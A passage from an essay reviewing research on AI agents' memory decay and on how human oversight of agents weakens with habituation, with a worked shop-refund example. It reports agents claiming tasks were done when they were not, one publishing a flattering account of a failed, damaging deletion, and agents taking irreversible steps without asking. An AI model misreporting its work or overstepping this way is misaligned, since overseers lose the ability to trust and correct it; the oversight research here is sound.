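Memory doesn't always produce gains like DeepSeek's. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, traced what agents did with each memory they received in 8,000 attempts to fix real software bugs. With three different memory systems, the share of bugs fixed stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the share without memory. Most of the memories were irrelevant to the bug, and the agents didn't use most of the relevant ones.

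The outcome of a task also did not show whether memory had helped. The agents failed in 23.2% of the attempts where they had used a memory well, and they succeeded in 5 of the 16 where a memory had done harm. A system that ranks lessons by task outcomes would misjudge many of these cases.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents given the correct fact failed to act on it about half the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and found that adding a memory of past episodes made none of them more reliable on long tasks and made six worse. Splitting a long task into shorter ones helped a good deal.

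One likely reason for the difference from IBM's results is that AppWorld tasks share procedures, such as reading a list page by page, whereas a lesson from one software bug is less useful for fixing the next.

### When the facts change

IBM built each memory once and froze it before the test. A deployed agent's memory has to stay accurate as conditions change. If the shop changes its courier, every lesson about the old courier's deadlines becomes wrong on the same day, but those lessons still look relevant to any question about deadlines.

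Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a change of this kind in *TEPA*. Their agent chose a tool for each task and remembered which tools had worked. The memories were right at first, but then the environment began to require different tools without notice. In 50 runs of 160 tasks each, an agent that kept every memory succeeded on 21.0% of tasks after the full reversal, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. When the tools worked on real files, the success rates were 20.3% and 29.8%, respectively.

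Replacing old memories with new ones didn't help because this version saved only successes. While the agent kept using the old tool, it had no successes to save, so the old memory stayed. This is the hot stove effect in reverse, since the agent sticks with an action that used to work and so gets no evidence about the alternative.

The system that Zhou and colleagues propose, TEPA, gives each memory a key, such as "tool for this kind of file", and counts the later results that support it ($s$) and conflict with it ($f$). It estimates the chance that the memory still holds as

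$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and moves the memory to an archive if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be slow. A memory with ten supporting results would need 25 conflicting ones before the agent dropped it. TEPA therefore also archives a memory when its success rate over recent results falls below 34%. With both rules, the agent succeeded on 95.0% of tasks after the reversal, and most of its errors came in the first few tries.

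Keeping everything is worse than having no memory when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

where $\xi$ is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated memory, $\eta$ the chance that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from memories that are still right. If the shop's agent retrieves an outdated deadline for 40% of its tickets and follows it nine times in ten, its other lessons have to raise its success rate by at least 36 points just to break even.

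The size of TEPA's advantage calls for some caution because these simulations used simple programs in place of the language model, and they followed memories more mechanically than a real model would. In a simulation of users who change their preferences, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 13.8% of the time after the reversal, while one without memory succeeded 83.7% of the time. The best version of TEPA succeeded 87.2% of the time after the reversal, but over the whole simulation it did no better than the agent without memory, so removing stale memories prevented harm without adding any benefit.

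When someone states the new fact directly, a simpler method is enough. On a test of this kind, which did use a language model, overwriting the old value scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, while keeping everything scored 58.3%. If a shop tells its agent about a policy change, the agent can overwrite the old rule. It needs something like TEPA for changes that nobody announces, such as a courier becoming slower.

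### Four ways an agent ages

Agents can also decline when nothing around them changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduce AgingBench, which measures how well an agent answers questions about its own history as that history grows. They ran more than 400 simulations of 50 to 200 sessions, with ten memory systems and six scenarios, including software planning and a personal assistant. They separate four kinds of ageing:

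- In *compression ageing*, the agent loses details as it writes and rewrites its memory.
- In *interference ageing*, the right fact is still in the store, but similar facts crowd it out.
- In *revision ageing*, the agent answers with a value that has since changed.
- In *maintenance ageing*, an event such as a change of model makes the agent lose facts it had kept.

The table gives some of the losses after 50 sessions, in percentage points. A negative number is a gain.

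| How the agent remembers, and its model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the full history, GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Keeps rewriting one short memory, GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Manages its own notes, GPT-4o mini | 76 | 17 | 50 | −21 |
| Manages its own notes, GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Manages its own notes, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

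An agent that searches its full history keeps everything but often retrieves an outdated value or someone else's. One that keeps rewriting a short memory stays current but forgets almost everything that hasn't changed. No system was best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues emphasise, but the last row is more encouraging than that suggests, because an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and keeping its own notes lost at most four points on any measure.

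A better model helped most when it wrote the memory itself. When it only read search results, it could not use facts that the search had missed. When the model was replaced in an agent that writes its own notes, the agent began handling those notes the way the new model does. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose stored facts, even without editing the memory directly.

To locate a fault, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. Let $A_1$ be the agent's normal accuracy, $A_2$ its accuracy when a perfect search picks entries from its own store, and $A_3$ its accuracy when it sees the relevant parts of the original history. Its total error is then

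$$1 - A_1 = (A_2 - A_1) + (A_3 - A_2) + (1 - A_3)$$

The terms on the right measure failures to find a fact, failures to store it, and failures to use it. Suppose the shop's agent scored 50%, 70% and 95%. Better search could then recover at most 20 points, and the shop would gain more by improving what the agent writes down.

AgingBench probably makes agents look more reliable than they are, because its main questions specify which fact to recall. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues instead asked for work that depended on the fact, such as an email to "my gym". Most of the faulty replies still looked complete, and agents asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of cases. The benchmark also tests memory for facts, and lessons about how to do a job may hold up differently over time.

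### What repeated summaries lose

Du gives a hypothetical example of an agent that forgets a rule about the production database after three summaries. Zahn and Chana (2026) measured a very similar loss in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They placed 20 unusual project rules in a long simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where the default is three. A model then summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the summary. 91% of the rules survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three.

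The model gave no sign that any rules were missing and kept producing work that broke them. It probably couldn't have detected the loss, because a summary that omits a retry limit still looks complete and the default limit looks reasonable.

The model was more likely to report that facts were missing. Zahn and Chana had it compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length, then asked about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and replied that it didn't have the other twelve. With only 20 questions, the true share of facts lost could be from about 40% to 80%. When all the facts fitted in the context window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost perfectly with as many as 7,000 facts, so the compression caused the loss.

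Safety rules don't seem to be better protected than other content when an agent's memory is shortened. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) applied a common shortening method to 50 real agent configurations, and only half of the safety constraints survived. Zahn and Chana instead store each fact as a separate database entry and look it up exactly. This preserved everything in their tests, a result that was almost guaranteed because the database never shortens an entry. The shop should likewise keep a rule such as "store credit for opened goods" in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session and that no summary can alter.

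### Checking a record before acting on it

TEPA drops a bad memory only after a few failures, which is too late if the first failure deletes somebody's work. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks the relevant records before the agent acts.

In their main experiment, the researchers gave coding agents 150 cases and changed one stored record in each. For example, a record might list a branch of the code as unprotected when the project now forbids overwriting it.

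| The record | Correct and safe outcomes (%) | Cases with an unsafe action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7 | 0 |
| Wrong | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Deleted | 45.3 | 9.3 |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3 | 0 |

Deleting the incorrect record made the agent much safer but hardly more useful, because it still lacked a fact it needed. When a job depends on a fact, the operator has to replace the incorrect entry with the correct one. This qualifies one of the main arguments for written memory, that an operator can simply delete a bad entry.

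When the agent proposes an action that would change something, StateWise removes or alters one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record. StateWise then checks the record against the live system without changing the system or, if the question is about what the developer wants, asks the developer. It saves the correction, has the agent plan again and checks the new plan before the agent carries it out.

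When StateWise corrects a record in memory, the correction also helps on later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, where only the memory store was kept between tasks, agents with a wrong record succeeded on 1.0% of the later tasks. Agents with StateWise succeeded on 92.7%, about the same as agents whose record had been right from the start. Telling the agent to refresh its information was much less effective, because the agent chose what to look at. It refreshed its information in 105 of 150 cases, and only 42.0% of the 150 ended correctly.

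StateWise scored higher with a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so some of its advantage must come from its extra checking and planning in general. The tests were also simple, with one planted error per case and a simulated developer who answered questions. Real projects may contain several wrong records that agree with each other.

Still, stale records seem to cause trouble in practice. Peng and colleagues examined 100 sessions between real users and coding agents. They found 40 probable cases in which an agent relied on old information despite evidence against it, and a failure, a user correction or an unsafe change followed. A model did the initial labelling, so the count is approximate.

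### Months of real use

Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmarks that finish in hours, even when they simulate months. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or removing it.

Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, gives one of the few long records of real use. Helwig worked with Claude Code on a single research project for eight months and recorded how its memory software performed during the last two. The small programs that run the memory started 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks. The failures were ordinary software faults, such as text in the wrong encoding. The record is good evidence that somebody can keep such a system running, but it doesn't show whether the memory improved the agent's work,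 because Helwig had no comparison without it. Helwig has published a plan for such a comparison.

Early in the project, in three sessions in a row, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the documents describing it were in its context each time. Later, the software selected 340 past decisions and dead ends as worth remembering, but reviewers kept only 106. Without that review, most of the stored memories would have been ones the reviewers didn't want.

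Helwig found only one close parallel, a study of 391 sessions on one project over about a month. The study concluded that accumulated rules and defensive instructions had made the agent's work worse. Two projects are too few to establish what usually happens, particularly since their software and upkeep habits differed.

### When memory helps and when it harms

A stronger model gets more from a memory, but strength alone doesn't keep the memory sound. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents solved a series of puzzles with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their own notes. All four models improved at first and then declined:

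| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The best scores are partly luck because each is the highest of many, so the last column is a fairer comparison with no memory. By then only Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead, though an operator who stopped measuring at the peak would have judged all four memories a success. GPT-5.5, by far the best at the puzzles, had little to gain from notes and ended ten points worse off.

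The rate of change determines how quickly upkeep becomes urgent. Suppose each ticket at the shop draws on one lesson. A correct lesson raises the chance of success by 10 points and an outdated one lowers it by 30. If a share $x$ of the lessons is out of date, the average effect is

$$10(1-x) - 30x = 10 - 40x$$

so memory does harm once more than a quarter of the lessons are out of date. If 5% of them expire each month and nobody removes any, the shop reaches that point in the sixth month. If only 1% expire each month, it takes more than two years. With a monthly check that catches every expired lesson, the share never goes above 5% and memory always adds at least eight points. These numbers are invented, and new lessons would slow the decline, but a trial lasting a few weeks would look equally good in all three cases.

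Which lessons the agent uses also matters, because an outdated lesson does no harm while it goes unused. But this can also hide outdated lessons, since one that rarely comes up may go years without a check. The shop would benefit from setting a review date for each lesson when the agent saves it, early for lessons about prices and couriers and late for lessons about how to read a long list.

*Always-On Agents* proposes a stricter standard, under which a system should get credit for learning only if its operator can trace a later failure to the memory that caused it, withdraw that memory and undo its effects on other memories. This is too demanding as a test of whether memory helps at all, since IBM's guidelines raised DeepSeek's score without any such ability. It makes more sense as a condition for letting an agent learn unattended, because an operator who can't find the cause of a decline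 can only let it continue or delete all the agent's memories.

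## Does operators' trust keep pace with what the agent has shown?

An operator will notice that an agent's memory has started causing harm only if someone still checks the agent's work. The shop's manager read every refund at first, then cut back to one in twenty after two hundred good ones. Several recent studies have measured how users of real agents change their supervision as they gain experience.

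### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses session records from people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 19, 2025 to track how often they let the agent act without asking permission and how often they interrupted it. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, such as running a command, unless users turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of the agent's turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

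The simplest explanation is that people check less as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, at least, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

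The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it looks. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one. Under automatic approval, they have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could become more common even if people corrected the agent no more often than before. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks. And the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many errors new and experienced users missed, which the session data don't include.

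*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. Of these, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A person can see these problems while the agent works. When an agent wrongly refunds an opened speaker, nobody sees a reason to interrupt. Anthropic's reading may well be right about visible mistakes, but a learning agent is most likely to store the mistakes nobody notices as successes.

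### How much step-by-step approval catches

Anthropic's later data suggest that step-by-step approval doesn't work well, which makes giving it up less of a loss. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to object when they have something substantial to judge.

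Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software swapped the command in one permission request for a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

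Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it has an interest in human reviewers looking bad. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which probably made them less careful than usual. But that was also true at the start of the session, so it doesn't explain why they got worse as it went on.

Similar evidence comes from other companies' agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by agents, mostly from GitHub, Cognition, OpenAI and Cursor. Across 11,429 reviews, approval rose and scrutiny declined. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that 65% of reviewers became more likely to approve agents' code with experience, even after adjusting for the date. Approval of human code showed no such trend over the same months, so the reviewers weren't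 just becoming more lenient in general. But they may have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved.

Being careful in general, or knowing about the risks, doesn't seem to make developers much less likely to approve an agent's actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it (70%, compared with 43% of the others). These are self-reports, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action without close review. But 21% said they often did this even when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

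### Automation complacency

Before AI agents existed, psychologists spent decades studying this problem in people who supervised other automated systems. They call it *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitor less when a machine does the work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. People who use agents are usually in this situation, because they hand work to an agent so that they can do something else.

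Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had an error that the checks missed. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

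Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with agents made no measurable difference to the fix rate, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

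A visible failure made people more careful, but a single success afterward may be enough to undo that. When a hidden error came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had done one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

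After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 28% of hidden errors before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that operators should tell reviewers what they missed.

### What 300 clean tasks prove

Suppose the shop's manager checks 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds no errors. If the agent gets a share $p$ of its tasks wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

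$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 300$, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

Now suppose that after task 250, the agent merged and rewrote most of its lessons. The version the shop is now running has done only the last 50 tasks, and for those the limit is about 6%. The agent may be as good as before, or better, but the manager now has much less evidence of it. The manager would not notice this from the record, which still shows 300 tasks and no errors.

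Both limits also assume that the manager catches every error. If the manager catches a share $d$ of them, the limit becomes $p_{\max}/d$. The table uses the 39% from Dissanayake and colleagues' study as an example of an imperfect reviewer.

| Clean checks of the present agent | Limit if the reviewer catches every error | Limit if the reviewer catches 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 15% |

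So a manager who believes the error rate is below 1% might be entitled to believe only that it is below 15%.

### Errors that become successes

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and gets 40 wrong. Its manager checks a random quarter of the tasks and recognises every error in that sample. On average, the manager finds 10 errors (usually between 5 and 15) and leaves 30 undetected. If the agent counts every task without a reported error as a success, it then records 990 successes, 30 of which are wrong.

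The checks measured the error rate well. They found ten errors in 250 tasks, or 4%, so the manager can estimate that about 30 more are probably hidden among the other 750. But the checks did little to clean up the memory store, where 3% of the recorded successes are false, compared with 4% if nobody had checked.

One discovered error can lead to others if they share a cause. If all 40 came from one wrong lesson, the manager would almost certainly find an example and could then search for the rest. If they came from ten wrong lessons that caused four errors each, the chance of missing any particular lesson would be

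$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

and about three of the ten would escape notice. The agent could go on to draw new lessons from the tasks they had influenced.

The shop can avoid much of this by having the agent record unchecked tasks as unchecked, rather than as successes, and write lessons only from tasks that somebody has confirmed. In this example that leaves 240 confirmed successes, which should be plenty to learn from.

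### When the agent says the job is done

An agent's reports on its own work can be false, although relying on them would take much less effort than checking the work. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents persistent memory, email accounts and broad control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report.

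In one of these cases, a researcher asked an agent to delete a confidential message. The agent reported that the message was gone, but the agent's owner could still see it in the mailbox, and the attempt had damaged the agent's own email setup. The next day, the owner asked for a summary of the previous day, and the agent published an account that presented its drastic method as effective. An agent that saved this conclusion as a lesson would have recorded a failed method as a successful one.

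*Agents of Chaos* points out that such a report creates a false record that people and other agents may rely on later. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so they didn't estimate how often this happens, and their setup ignored the agent software's security recommendations. But ordinary users see the problem too. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed that work was complete when parts of it were missing or broken.

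A manager should therefore check what the agent did, using payment records or the warehouse's notes, before reading the agent's account of it. A persuasive explanation may make the check worse. *Waypoint* (2026) cites earlier research that found explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, while showing sources can help them judge how much to rely on it.

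### The case for autonomy earned by track record

There is still a good argument for giving an agent more freedom as its record grows. The record comes from the operator's own work, so it is more relevant than a benchmark. Human attention is also limited. Wu and colleagues found that 63% of developers rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. If people spend that effort on hundreds of harmless requests, they will have less left for the few that matter. Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells an agent, but its experiment with the dangerous commands supports the point.

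Suppose an agent handles a shop's refunds, checking a refund costs $1 of staff time, and a wrong refund costs the shop $50. Checking every refund is worthwhile only if more than 2% are wrong. After 300 clean checks, the manager can be fairly sure that the error rate is lower than that and can stop checking every one. If the agent then rewrites its memory, none of those checks cover the changed agent. Even after 50 new clean checks, the manager could be fairly sure only that the error rate is below about 6%, so checking every refund may again be worth the cost for a while.

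One objection to handing control to an agent is that the operator may be unable to take it back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people become less able to oversee agents as they delegate more. It cites experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A manager who hasn't worked through a refund in a year may no longer recognise a wrong one. This seems to me to be about how an operator should hand over control rather than a reason never to do so, and it supports keeping some checks permanently.

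### Random checks that continue

Experiments on automation support the same conclusion. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes it as well established that returning control to people from time to time can prevent complacency. The shop could have staff answer some tickets without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two sets of answers.

How many checks the shop needs depends on the mistakes it wants to catch. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tickets a week and a new lesson causes it to get 2% of them wrong. With 50 random checks a week, the manager has a 64% chance of seeing one of these mistakes in the first week and an 87% chance within two. With 10 checks a week, the chance in the first week is 18%, and it takes more than eleven weeks to reach 90%. With no checks, the manager has to wait for a complaint that may never come. The minimum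 is better set as a number of checks than as a percentage of tickets, because the chance of catching mistakes that occur at a given rate depends almost entirely on the number checked.

The shop should also check its reviewers. It could slip a few deliberately wrong tickets into the review pile, as in Anthropic's experiment, and count how many the staff catch. That would give the manager a measured value for $d$, as long as the wrong tickets stay out of the agent's memory.

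### Separate records for separate tasks

A good record on refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a fraud claim. Yet people don't seem to distinguish much between kinds of work when they give agents autonomy. When Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in eleven kinds of work, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation and differences between kinds of work only 2%. They suggest this may be because many agents apply the same permissions to a whole session or project.

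Keeping a separate record for each kind of task leaves less evidence for each. If the shop's 300 clean checks cover six kinds of task equally, each kind has 50, and the limit for each is 6% instead of 1%. It would be reasonable to group similar tasks, such as questions about sizes and about delivery times, but not tasks with very different stakes.

For large payments, no realistic record is long enough to justify ending the checks. If a wrong payment costs $5,000 and a check still costs $1, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.02%. To rule out a higher rate, the manager would need about 15,000 checks in a row without an error. A person should keep approving those payments, along with other actions that are costly and hard to undo. This needn't be much work, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public service are irreversible. Reviewers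 are also less likely to approve such requests out of habit if they see only a few a day.

### Partial resets after a change

When an agent's memory changes materially, treating the whole record as current is too generous, but throwing it away is usually too strict. The model and most of the lessons may be the same as before. One way to compromise is to count each old check as a fraction $w$ of a new one. With 250 old checks and 50 new ones, the manager has the equivalent of

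$$n = 50 + 250w$$

clean checks. If $w$ is 0.5, that is 175, and the limit on the error rate is 1.7%. If $w$ is 0.2, it is 100, and the limit is 3%.

The operator has to choose the fraction by judgement, because statistics can't determine it. It should be near 1 for a corrected spelling in one lesson, and near 0 for a new model or a complete rewrite of the store. Running the old and new snapshots on the same cases gives the operator some guidance. If they nearly always agree, the old record is still informative.

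A new lesson about refunds should reduce the weight of the agent's refund record a lot and of its other records a little, because a habit from one job can affect an unrelated one. *The Memory Trap (2026)* reports that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions. In one of its tests, an agent cleans up files and saves what it learned, then has to change a payment in a new session. The test measures whether it takes an irreversible step without asking or checking.

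An agent that learns constantly may never build up a long record. Suppose its memory changes materially every week, the manager does $m$ checks a week without finding an error, and each change multiplies the weight of all earlier checks by $w$. The record then levels off at the equivalent of

$$\frac{m}{1-w}$$

checks. With 50 checks a week and a $w$ of 0.5, that is 100, so the manager can never be confident that the error rate is below 3%, however many years the agent works without a known mistake. To get the limit down to 1%, the shop would have to do about 150 checks a week or let the agent update its memory less often.
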